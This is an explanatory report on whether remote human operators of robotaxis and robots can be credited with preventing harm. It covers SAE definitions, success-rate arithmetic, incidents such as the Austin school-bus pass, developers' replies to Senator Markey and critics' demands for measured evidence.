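# Field evidence for the effectiveness of remote human intervention in autonomous vehicles and robots

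## What it means to credit a remote operator with preventing harm

A remote operator is a person who helps a robotaxi, driverless truck or other robot from a distance, over a wireless link. Developers employ remote operators because the machines still meet situations they cannot handle alone, such as a police officer's hand signal, unusual roadworks or a fault that has stopped the vehicle in a traffic lane. Often these situations can cause nothing worse than a delay. Sometimes, though, a person may be hurt unless the operator does the right thing in time, and the developer's argument that the machine is safe may depend on the operator doing so.

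Engineers call this giving the operator credit, a term older than driverless cars. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has guidance on crediting manual actions by plant operators, in which analysts compare the time available for an action with the time it requires. A credit is a claim about how often the operator prevents harm when help is needed. Field data can show whether that claim is true. Most public data concern road vehicles, which may differ from pavement and warehouse robots in speed, hazards and staffing.

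### Advice, driving and watching

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering body whose document J3016 separates remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to steer and brake for itself, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. The two can be hard to tell apart by looking at a control room. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software, which it divides into stages that sense the surroundings, plan a path and act on the plan. Input counts as assistance if it enters at the sensing or planning stage, and as driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. By this definition, a person at a steering wheel can still be only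 an assistant. Suppose a vehicle has stopped because its software cannot determine whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow. The operator steers round the patch or straight over it, the software uses that input to classify the patch, and the vehicle then does its own driving.

The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving affects who can catch a mistake. Shi and colleagues explain that German law requires a vehicle to check any manoeuvre its remote assistant proposes and to refuse one that would put somebody at risk. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the American company's robotaxis can use or reject the advice they receive. In remote driving, the operator has to avoid collisions, perhaps with some help from software. SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026) reports that, of the seven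 companies Senator Edward Markey questioned in early 2026, only Tesla authorizes its remote operators to drive its robotaxis directly.

However, if an assistant declares an area drivable, the vehicle may disregard an object it had already detected there, and its collision avoidance may then fail. Shi and colleagues would require continuous monitoring in that case.

Waymo's remote operators generally respond to requests from vehicles rather than monitor them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier British trials in which a safety driver sat in the car and continually watched its surroundings. Under the trial code, a remote operator could replace that driver only with the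 same level of oversight. An operator who waits for requests provides less oversight, because a vehicle may fail to recognise that it is in trouble.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to make an emergency stop and work through the possible consequences of five. In most of these cases, the car could safely reach a minimal risk condition on its own, meaning the stable stopped state that a vehicle enters when it cannot or should not continue. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its design limits, so they ask whether someone outside the car should monitor it constantly. They relied on brainstorming with at most eight participants, so their work can show that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

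It is therefore useful to count requests and demands separately. A request is a call for help from the machine. A demand is an occasion on which harm is likely unless the remote operator acts correctly, whether or not the machine asked for help. Many requests are made only to get a trip moving again, and J3016 defines remote assistance by that purpose. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a situation the vehicle cannot manage could also lead to unreasonable risk, and a request made in such a situation may well be a demand too. A demand that produces no request, or that no operator notices, is a missed demand.

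### The arithmetic of a credit

Developers make their claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case to describe what triggers remote assistance, the response times, the data that the operator sees, the average and maximum latency (the transmission delay between vehicle and operator), and the operators' training. A developer could describe all of these without stating how often remote assistance works.

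A safety case that does count on the operator contains, openly or not, a credited intervention rate, which is the share of demands that it assumes the operator will resolve in time. The hazard that is left over follows from a short formula:

remaining hazard rate = demand rate × (1 − intervention success rate)

Suppose a fleet meets 100 demands per million miles (an invented figure). If operators resolve 99% of them, as the developer claims, 1 demand per million miles remains unresolved. If they actually resolve 90%, 10 remain, which is ten times the hazard. Over four million miles, roughly what Waymo's fleet drives in a week, 4 demands would go unresolved at the claimed rate and 40 at the lower rate.

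Safety engineers usually work with the probability of failure on demand (one minus the success rate), which is 0.01 in the claimed case and 0.1 in the true one. They treat these two values quite differently. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE on hazardous sites such as chemical plants, covers alarms that need a person to respond. If the sensor, alarm, person and the equipment the person operates together cut the risk by a factor of up to ten, HSE classes the arrangement as low integrity. An arrangement that cuts the risk by more than that counts as a safety instrumented system and falls under a more demanding standard. A 90% success rate is right at that boundary, and 99% is far beyond it. The guidance does not bind vehicle developers, but it gives an idea of how much an assessor would have to believe to accept a claim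 of 99%.

The formula's accuracy depends on an accurate count of demands. Suppose that 20 of the 100 demands produce no request and that operators resolve 99% of the other 80. The success rate calculated from a log of requests would be 99%, but the true rate would be about 79%, with nearly 21 demands per million miles unresolved.

It also leaves out harm the operator causes. A wrong answer can send a vehicle that was waiting safely into danger, and this can happen on any request, including the many that are not demands. Where requests greatly outnumber demands, even a low rate of dangerous answers might cancel much of the benefit. A complete account would estimate that harm separately and add it to the remaining hazard rate.

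### The chain behind a success rate

An intervention succeeds only if something detects the need, an operator connects, understands the situation and decides correctly, and the machine then carries out the decision in time. The table follows 100 demands through these steps, using made-up but fairly generous figures.

| Step | Chance of success, given success so far | Demands still on course |
|---|---|---|
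| Something detects the need | 0.95 | 95.0 |
| An operator connects | 0.98 | 93.1 |
| The operator understands and decides correctly | 0.97 | 90.3 |
| The machine carries out the answer in time | 0.99 | 89.4 |

The whole chain succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.894. More than one demand in ten therefore goes unresolved, even though each step succeeds at least 95% of the time. Even with faultless operators, the chain could not reach the claimed 99%, because detection succeeds only 95% of the time. Four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 99.75% of the time for the chain to reach 99%.

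Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The 0.97 describes operators' judgement on detected demands that reached an operator, so a developer cannot replace it with a score from training exercises or routine requests. The factors can also be correlated. Heavy rain that hides a pedestrian from the vehicle's cameras will also obscure the operator's view. Better detection might even lower the third factor for a while if the newly detected demands are the hard ones.

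This dependence makes it hard to treat the operator as a separate safeguard. According to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, layer of protection analysis, a method from the chemical industry, credits a safeguard only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards, capable of the task, kept in working order, and proven to meet the failure probability the analyst has chosen. Some companies find human error so hard to estimate that they give people no credit. Independence is particularly difficult for a remote operator because, as Kröger and Brettin note, the stranded vehicle is also the operator's main source of information. If a sensor fault caused the stop, the operator may be relying on the same faulty sensor.

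In nuclear safety, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) divides an operator's action into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams, and calculates the probability of human error from the ways these can fail. A similar analysis of a remote operator must also include the vehicle's software and the network.

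An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why each step of a remote intervention should be assessed separately. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The vehicle sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. The software detected the need for help, an operator connected, and the vehicle carried out the answer, so the only step that failed was the agent's judgement. A log of answered requests or response times could have listed the episode as a success.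 The vehicle was free to reject the advice, but that did not prevent the error. If it would have stayed stopped without an answer, the episode should be counted as harm introduced by the operator.

### Credit for a named hazard

A single success rate for all remote operators would mean very little. When NRC reviews changes to the human actions that a nuclear plant credits for safety, it first screens those actions for their importance to risk to decide how closely to review them. Commenters on the guidance about manual actions wanted NRC to allow credit for actions outside the emergency operating procedures and the main control room, but its staff kept the limits. For driverless vehicles, too, it makes sense to credit a remote operator only with preventing a specific hazard. Three examples show how much the required evidence would differ between hazards.

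The first case is a vehicle that has stopped and is blocking a lane. The operator may have minutes to act, but moving the vehicle is not automatically a success. Kröger and Brettin point out that on a motorway there is a strong reason to move it to the hard shoulder, but the connection may drop halfway, a faulty vehicle may swerve into the next lane, and a vehicle that suddenly sets off may confuse drivers who expect it to stay put. They think operator errors are rather likely in such situations, though fewer with experience. They base this on studying the task and did not measure an error rate. Field evidence would have to cover how long vehicles stood in the lane, what happened while they moved and who finally cleared them. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses, first responders had to step in, either to get remote assistance or to disable the self-driving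 system by hand. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle, so the total number of agents on duty is a poor indicator of how quickly one of them can clear a lane.

When remote agents judge whether a school bus's signals are on, the relevant measure is accuracy, but an average can be badly misleading. If the signals are off in 95 of every 100 prompts, an agent who always answers "No" will be right 95% of the time but wrong about every bus that is loading children. The more useful figure is the share of correct answers when the signals are on, which can be calculated only if someone knows the signals' actual state. In Austin, the bus's stop-arm cameras recorded the scene independently of Waymo.

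A remote operator has hardly any time to help when a collision is imminent. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, records that the vehicle braked before the impact and that the child reported minor injuries. A remote operator then called 911 and later directed the vehicle to move to the kerb. Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States. If the delay is the same in both directions, a vehicle at 17 mph covers more than two metres while an image reaches the operator and a response returns, not counting the operator's reaction time. A safety case might reasonably credit the operator with summoning help and clearing the lane,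 but to show that such a collision would be prevented, it would need evidence about the vehicle's own braking.

### Kinds of evidence, and how much of it to ask for

Four kinds of field evidence are relevant to a credited intervention rate. Records of real interventions show outcomes and timing under working conditions, but they include missed demands only if someone looks for them. In unannounced drills, a tester stages a demand without the operator knowing it is a test, which makes it possible to study hazards too rare to wait for. Reviews of near misses may uncover demands that nobody noticed at the time. Trends in operator error show whether an old success rate still holds after the fleet grows or the software changes, and they could also test the expectation that errors fall with experience.

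People disagree about how much of this evidence a developer should have to produce. Most developers hold that the vehicle keeps itself safe and the operator only advises it, so they see little credit to prove. Critics want measured field results before a safety case relies on the operator. Specialists in human reliability, the study of how often people fail at defined tasks, would allow a provisional credit that analysts estimate from the task and comparable work, then correct as field data come in.

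## Why developers rarely publish intervention figures

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey wrote to the seven developers to ask how often their vehicles request remote assistance and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. All seven replied, but none gave a rate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The letters also asked about latency, incidents, training and internal policies, but not how often operators resolve a particular hazard in time (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). How the companies would respond to a question about success rates is therefore partly guesswork.

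Markey's office published the replies in a single file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from a developer of driverless trucks. Together, the replies give the fullest public account of why developers think intervention figures are the wrong thing to ask for.

### The case for judging a fleet by its crashes

The developers' argument starts with the vehicle's ability to reject remote advice. The robotaxi developer Motional writes that its vehicle will not proceed if it detects an object in its planned path, whatever the remote agent has suggested. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that even if delay leaves the operator looking at an outdated picture, the vehicle will not act on advice that conflicts with its current sensor data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected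 a cyclist about to enter that path. Waymo also says it checks every software release to confirm that its vehicles behave as designed.

Developers also plan for cases where no remote human answers. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro, another developer of self-driving systems, design their vehicles to reach a safe state if the connection drops. Waymo says in its letter that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers, and that remote assistance is not designed for real-time collision avoidance.

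If vehicles reject bad advice and stop safely when they get none, an operator's error rate has little bearing on whether anyone gets hurt, so crashes are the right thing to count. Counting crashes is also practical, because the total includes any crash that an operator causes or fails to prevent, and nobody has to decide which requests for help were really demands.

Waymo has a strong record by this measure. In its letter to Markey, it cited 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over 127 million miles. In September 2026, it extended the analysis to more than 270 million miles and reported 95% fewer such crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for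 human drivers.

These figures are good evidence about the whole system but show little about the operators' part in it. Waymo's reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82%, implies that about 185 still happened. If wrong remote answers caused one injury crash every 20 million miles, they would account for 13 or 14 of those. A count of 185 varies by about 14 through chance alone, so nobody could detect the operators' contribution from the total. The total also can't be used to predict what would happen if each operator covered twice as many vehicles, and it leaves out dangerous events that end without a crash, such as the school bus incident in Austin.

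The argument also depends on a stop being safe wherever it happens, but a dark intersection is a poor place for a vehicle to wait. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance to confirm that they may go, and wait for the answer. From about 5 pm, requests far exceeded their usual volume and answers slowed. Some vehicles stood at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. First responders had to move two vehicles by hand. The filing mentions no injuries.

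The blackout also bears on Waymo's statement that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system. That may be true of the driving system. For the operators, the number of requests determines how often one of them is free to help. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to calculate this for vehicles merging onto motorways:

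share of requests that find no operator free = (aᵏ / k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here k is the number of operators and a is the average number who would be busy if an operator were always available for each request. With ten operators and enough requests to keep five busy, no operator is free for 1.8% of requests. If requests double, the share rises to 21%. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which they do not when a whole district loses power, so the real share could be higher.

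Some companies describe their operators as contributing to safety. When a Waymo vehicle requests help even though it could confidently proceed alone, the company calls the request "a helpful safety redundancy", and Tesla writes that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". But Motional says it does not use remote assistance as a failsafe. A company could say without contradiction that its operators make the service safer, even if its safety case does not count their contribution.

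Tesla has the most difficulty maintaining this stance because it permits remote driving. As a last resort, its operators can take control of a stationary or barely moving vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph, for example to get it out of a compromising position. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a report with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, of a crash classed as a remote operator collision.

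### What the companies withheld and what they measure

The letters differ in the reasons they give, and several describe internal measures of how well operators perform.

| Company | Answer on how often vehicles request help | How it measures operators |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Trade secret; raw count "not material" | Correctness and handling time |
| May Mobility | Confidential; no standard metric, so figures could mislead | Session data, and observation of accuracy and decisions |
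| Nuro | No figure; cites security, privacy and confidentiality | Performance monitoring, with no measure named |
| Tesla | Leaves the question out; cites trade secrets | Random audits of whether operators took the correct action |
| Aurora | Frequency "varies"; operational details are proprietary | Efficiency and performance with its remote assistance tools |
| Motional | No rate, but a breakdown by type of request | Successful completion, and time to connect and resolve |
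| Zoox | No figure | Regular tests and audits |

Waymo makes the most detailed case for secrecy. It argues that request rates would show competitors its engineering progress, its plans for growth and how its customer service works. This is plausible, since a falling request rate is a fair sign that the software is improving. However, Waymo also lists its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, in a letter that gives both the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. (The ratio for a particular type of request could still be secret.)

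Competitors can learn a good deal about Waymo's business from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the regulator's data to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026. Hubbard also reported that nearly half of all miles were driven without a passenger. Some developers publish measures of their own progress. PlusAI, which makes software for driverless trucks, put its "safety case readiness" at 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

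May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, raises the better objection that its request rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies' rates can't be compared without a standard definition. One company might count every confirmation as a session while another counts only new routes. This is a good reason not to rank companies by request rate, but it has less force when an assessor checks a company's results against its own claim, which requires only one definition, applied consistently.

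Developers may withhold intervention figures even when a standard definition exists. California's commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo claims confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. At a hearing on January 9, 2026, it also claimed confidentiality for data on stoppages during the blackout. Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed 1,593 of them, but said it was not waiving confidentiality for any other data.

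The disclosure was informative, but it also supported May Mobility's point that counts can mislead. In over 96% of the 1,593 stoppages, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. Waymo says that the total includes vehicles delayed by ordinary traffic, and that only expert review of each stop could show whether remote help was needed. The stoppages therefore can't all be treated as failures of remote assistance. Nor is the 96% a success rate, since a vehicle could block an intersection for several minutes and still count among those that drove on.

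Motional disclosed more than most developers. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This suggests that its vehicles have become better at passing such obstacles, but the percentages do not show how the total number of interactions has changed. For every 100 interactions in 2022, about 10 had other causes. If that number stayed at 10, the total has fallen to fewer than 11, but if it grew to 94, the total is still 100. Motional also writes that remote assistance has not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss. It does not explain how it searched for near misses, and a missed demand would be easy to overlook.

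Zoox gave no request rate or count of incidents. It pointed instead to its crash reports to NHTSA, and it does not ask NHTSA to keep the narratives in those reports confidential. Waymo does not request confidentiality for its collision narratives either. Readers can therefore learn about some failures of remote assistance, but only those that end in a reportable crash, and the narratives give no count of successful interventions for comparison.

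The internal measures matter more for a credited intervention rate. Waymo scores its agents for correctness, Motional records whether they complete an interaction successfully, and Tesla's auditors check whether operators took the right action. Several companies therefore have some of the data needed to calculate a success rate. Someone would still have to sort the requests by hazard and look for missed demands to produce the rate that a safety case needs. That would take work, but May Mobility already keeps a database of interactions and records its agents' screens.

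### Cruise's figures and the disengagement reports

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed figures in late 2023 after a press report about its reliance on remote staff. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on Hacker News that Cruise's vehicles received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. Both Gizmodo and Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* quote his statement. Cruise later added that sessions typically occurred every four to five miles and that the vehicle often initiated them proactively.

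The two figures are compatible. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, a vehicle takes 24 to 30 minutes to cover four to five miles. Between 2% and 4% of that time is roughly 30 to 70 seconds, a believable length for a session. However, neither figure measures how many sessions were demands or how often the operators were right.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from Cruise's figures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already complained of "almost zero public disclosure" across the industry. In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, he took Vogt's reply as confirmation that supposedly driverless cars needed very regular human intervention. *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* argued that frequent requests were not a safety matter and did not hurt the service's commercial prospects. The number of requests could not settle the disagreement, and its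 meaning changed as others repeated it. Hickert and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Cruise had triggered one "remote intervention" every 2.5 to 5 miles, a phrase that could easily suggest a human stepping in to prevent an accident.

Cruise lost its California driverless permits because of a crash on October 2, 2023, and its conduct afterwards, according to Fortune (2023). Officials accused the company of leaving out facts about the crash. The state suspended the permits before Vogt published his figures, so the figures did not cause the suspension, though they brought Cruise hostile attention at a very bad time. Cruise soon grounded its whole fleet, and Vogt resigned on November 20, so other companies might still see the episode as a warning against openness.

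California's disengagement reports are an older example of a count that confused people. For years the state required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report how often a vehicle left autonomous mode because of a failure or because safety required a human driver to take over. Waymo reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, or about one every 30,000 miles. Yet Senator Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo remote operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to "disengage" the system about 30 times a day, which is more than Waymo reported for all of 2020.

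Markey's office calls the discrepancy unexplained. The operator may have used the word for any time he helped a vehicle, and most of those occasions would fall outside the state's definition. Even when everyone uses the same definition, a company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in a city centre. If the public treats a low number as a mark of quality, companies have a reason to avoid difficult roads or interpret the definition narrowly. Publishing intervention rates could create similar incentives unless companies also reported the hazard, the driving conditions and what they counted as a success.

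### Whether a different kind of disclosure would meet the objections

Developers that withhold their current request rate could still publish a success rate for a named hazard, publish figures after a delay, or submit them confidentially to a regulator or an independent assessor.

Waymo's objection that request counts are not material would not apply to a success rate by hazard, because a credit is a claim about that rate. The trade-secret objection would apply only in part. If a company reported that its agents correctly answered 99% of prompts about school buses with flashing signals, a competitor would learn little about how to build a better vehicle. But readers would also want to know how many prompts the percentage was based on, and that number could reveal the request rate. If the company reported 5,200 such prompts in a quarter when its fleet was known to have driven 52 million miles,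 anyone could work out that its vehicles sent one every 10,000 miles on average. To avoid this, the company could publish only a cautious lower estimate of the success rate and let an assessor see the count.

Delaying publication would make request rates less useful to competitors, since a figure from 18 months ago describes software that the developer has probably replaced. It would also strengthen May Mobility's objection, because the company already warns that past results do not indicate future performance. But if last year's results do not indicate this year's performance, they cannot support a credit in this year's safety case, and the developer would need fresh evidence after each major change.

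None of the stated objections clearly rules out a confidential submission. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". Aurora offered Markey's staff a briefing that would protect its proprietary information, and Tesla offered to discuss alternatives "through the appropriate channels". Companies already share other information confidentially. In November 2026, Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about its new Cybercab, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found no information in the public version. Waymo has also let an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examine its remote assistance programme. If companies submitted intervention figures confidentially, the public would still have to rely on whoever had seen them.

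Companies may also have unstated motives for withholding figures, such as fear of legal liability. A developer that publishes a 98% success rate also admits to failing 2% of the time, and a lawyer for an injured person would certainly quote that. Delaying publication would not help much, because lawsuits can last for years. Keeping the figures confidential would not fully protect the company either, since a US court can order it to produce unpublished records. Fear of liability might therefore explain why a company avoids calculating a success rate better than it explains why a company keeps an existing one secret. However, courts can also order companies to produce their internal audits, and companies carry those out anyway.

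Concern about a company's valuation would explain quite well why it keeps the number of help requests secret. Investors who believe a vehicle drives itself may be alarmed to learn that it requests help every few miles, as some of Cruise's critics were. A high success rate for remote interventions in a serious hazard should worry them less, but a low rate would be bad news whenever it was published. Submitting the figures confidentially would remove most of this concern.

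The wish to hide labour costs is a weaker explanation. Vogt volunteered that Cruise's use of remote assistance was already too low for further reductions to save much money, and Waymo has published its total number of agents on duty. A developer might still keep its request rate secret to hide its staffing costs, but it would not need to withhold success rates for each type of hazard. The number of operators a fleet needs depends on how often vehicles ask for help and how long each session takes, and neither can be worked out from a success rate.

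Developers may also have no figures to publish, because a company that believes its vehicles are safe without remote help has little reason to calculate how often that help prevents harm. Markey could test this by asking each company whether its safety case relies on a remote operator for any hazard and, if so, how often.

All seven letters concern road vehicles, so they provide no evidence about what makers of delivery robots or humanoid robots measure or would be willing to publish. Those makers may also have different reasons for secrecy. If a humanoid robot is sold as an autonomous helper, customers could care more about how much of its work a remote operator does than about any safety figure, and its maker might keep that share secret even if nobody had ever been at risk.

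## Why critics want measured evidence before any credit

Most of the companies that answered Senator Markey argued that their vehicles stay safe whatever the remote operator does, but critics want proof. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, wrote in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (February 2026) that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Markey (2026), in his letters to the companies, called remote operators "a critical backup". Neither man uses the term "credited intervention rate", but if a developer has to show that the combination is safe, it also has to show any part of that safety it credits to the operator. Critics put the burden of proof on the developer because it makes the claim and holds the data.

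Other critics object to weak federal scrutiny in general. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee that a draft federal bill would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

### What Markey's office found

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is the fullest statement of the critics' case. It is the work of one senator's office, although some news coverage calls it a Senate report. Markey's staff put 14 questions to each of seven companies, followed up by email and compared the answers. They relied mainly on the companies' own answers, so they could learn what the industry was willing to disclose but not how well its operators perform.

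The office's first finding is that the companies did not disclose how often operators intervene. It treats this mainly as a question about autonomy, since a car that often needs help is less self-sufficient than its maker suggests. In another finding, the office writes that all seven companies claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, and that the Austin school bus incident casts doubt on this. "All seven" seems too strong, because Tesla's letter contains no such promise. The letter describes the 10 mph cap and the checks the vehicle makes of the connection and its own condition before it accepts a command. These limits reduce the damage a wrong command can do, but the vehicle could still obey it.

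The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wants remote assistance to meet "clear safety benchmarks before these companies scale further onto public roads". When it published the findings, the office announced that a bill would soon follow, with standards for operators' location and qualifications, limits on latency, and "robust reporting requirements". The announcement did not specify what companies would report, and Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill as of early December 2026.

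An earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, is more specific. Introduced in January, it would make NHTSA collect figures on miles driven, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Companies would report monthly and NHTSA would publish the data, according to Congress.wiki (2026), which recorded no progress on the bill by June. The text of the *AV Safety Data Act* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) counts a vehicle as stopped if it stands in a travel lane and cannot proceed without, among other things, a remote operator's assistance. An assessor could use these data to calculate how often vehicles get stuck per mile, but not how often operators resolve the problem in time.

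Other federal proposals have advanced further but would require less. On May 22, 2026, a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that includes a national framework for driverless trucks (Holland & Knight, 2026). Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes a provision that would require the trucks' remote assistants and remote drivers to be in the United States. A company could comply with that provision without measuring how well these workers perform. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA has also previewed guidance on safety cases and remote operations. That guidance could matter more if it addresses how developers should justify claiming credit for remote intervention.

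### Demands that produce no request

Critics' first objection to relying on request logs is that the logs can omit situations the vehicle does not recognise. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) gives the example of a pedestrian wearing an unusual colour. If the software neither detects the person nor registers that the scene is outside its training, it will not request help. He adds that vehicles from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. In his view, many robotaxi incidents happen because the vehicle did not detect that it needed to call a human.

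Koopman gives no count, so "many" is a judgement. The missing cases are probably worse than average, though, because a vehicle that fails to recognise trouble will carry on at speed when it would otherwise usually slow down or stop. In Cruise's October 2023 crash, for example, the robotaxi hit a pedestrian, then began a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safer and dragged her underneath it. It did not wait for remote help first, so even a perfect operator could not have prevented the dragging.

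Koopman also warns that counting requests can reduce safety if managers are under pressure to lower the count. Suppose a developer adjusts its software so that vehicles request help in 70 of every 100 situations that require it, down from 90, and operators still resolve 99% of the requests they receive. The company can report fewer requests and the same success rate, even though unresolved situations have risen from about 11 to about 31 per 100.

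### Vehicles that wait for an answer

Waymo told a Senate hearing that a remote assistant's advice is "just one additional input" to a vehicle that remains in control. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal has also been one computer input among many for decades, and the person pressing it is still driving. He suggests that when Waymo's vehicles request help, they may drop for a few tens of seconds to SAE Level 2, at which a human must supervise the car. This seems to go too far, because Level 2 assumes a driver who watches the road throughout, and an agent answering a prompt does not.

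His narrower point is better. The operator is optional if a vehicle proceeds on its own when nobody answers, but if it waits for a reply, the operator, whatever the company calls the job, decides when it moves.

That dependence affects safety only where waiting is dangerous, as in a motorway lane. Markey's office points out that the companies' fallback plans assume the vehicle can get off the road without guidance. For cases in which it cannot, Waymo says in its letter that a specialist can prompt a stopped vehicle to move at 2 mph from the lane onto the shoulder of a high-speed road. As of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training, so a safety case that gave it credit would have no field record to support that credit.

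Koopman also doubts that a person can take over quickly. He thinks ten seconds may be enough on an empty highway, but an operator called into a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute, and perhaps more with poor video and no feel for the vehicle's movement. These are estimates, not measurements. If they are roughly right, an operator who is called in occasionally can reliably help only after the vehicle has stabilized itself.

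### Advice the vehicle cannot check

Developers answer that a vehicle can always refuse bad advice. Interiano says Aurora's truck will act on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so, "to the full extent of its capability". That qualification is important because a vehicle can refuse only advice it can recognise as unsafe.

A vehicle can surely overrule some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the vehicle's sensors can detect the van even if the agent missed it. If the vehicle has requested help because it cannot determine what a signal means, it has much less basis for overruling the answer. Koopman describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo vehicle that a red light was green. The vehicle entered the intersection and had a mishap with a crossing car that had the right of way, though nobody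 was seriously hurt. The Austin error also concerned the meaning of a signal. Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that vehicles sometimes accept dangerous advice.

The rejection rate therefore needs to be measured separately for each type of advice. If agents gave 500 dangerous paths and 500 dangerous answers about signals, and vehicles rejected 98% of the paths but only 20% of the answers, the overall rejection rate would be 59%, which is far from either rate. Ten bad paths and 400 bad answers would get through. A developer could measure both rates without endangering anyone by feeding deliberately wrong advice to its software in simulation. Waymo's letter gives no rejection rate.

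### What a clean crash record leaves open

Developers would rather be judged by crashes. The trouble is that crashes caused by failed interventions can be so rare that good and bad operators produce the same record. The expected number is:

expected crashes = demands × (1 − success rate) × chance that an unresolved demand causes a crash

Suppose a fleet encounters 20 demands in 10 million miles, and one unresolved demand in ten causes a crash. The last column assumes that these crashes are independent.

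| Operators' success rate | Expected crashes in 10 million miles | Chance of no such crash |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0% | 2 | 14% |

Operators who succeed 99% of the time and operators who succeed 80% of the time will both usually have zero crashes, although the second group fails 20 times as often. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing a clean record should afterward favor 99% by odds of only about three to two.

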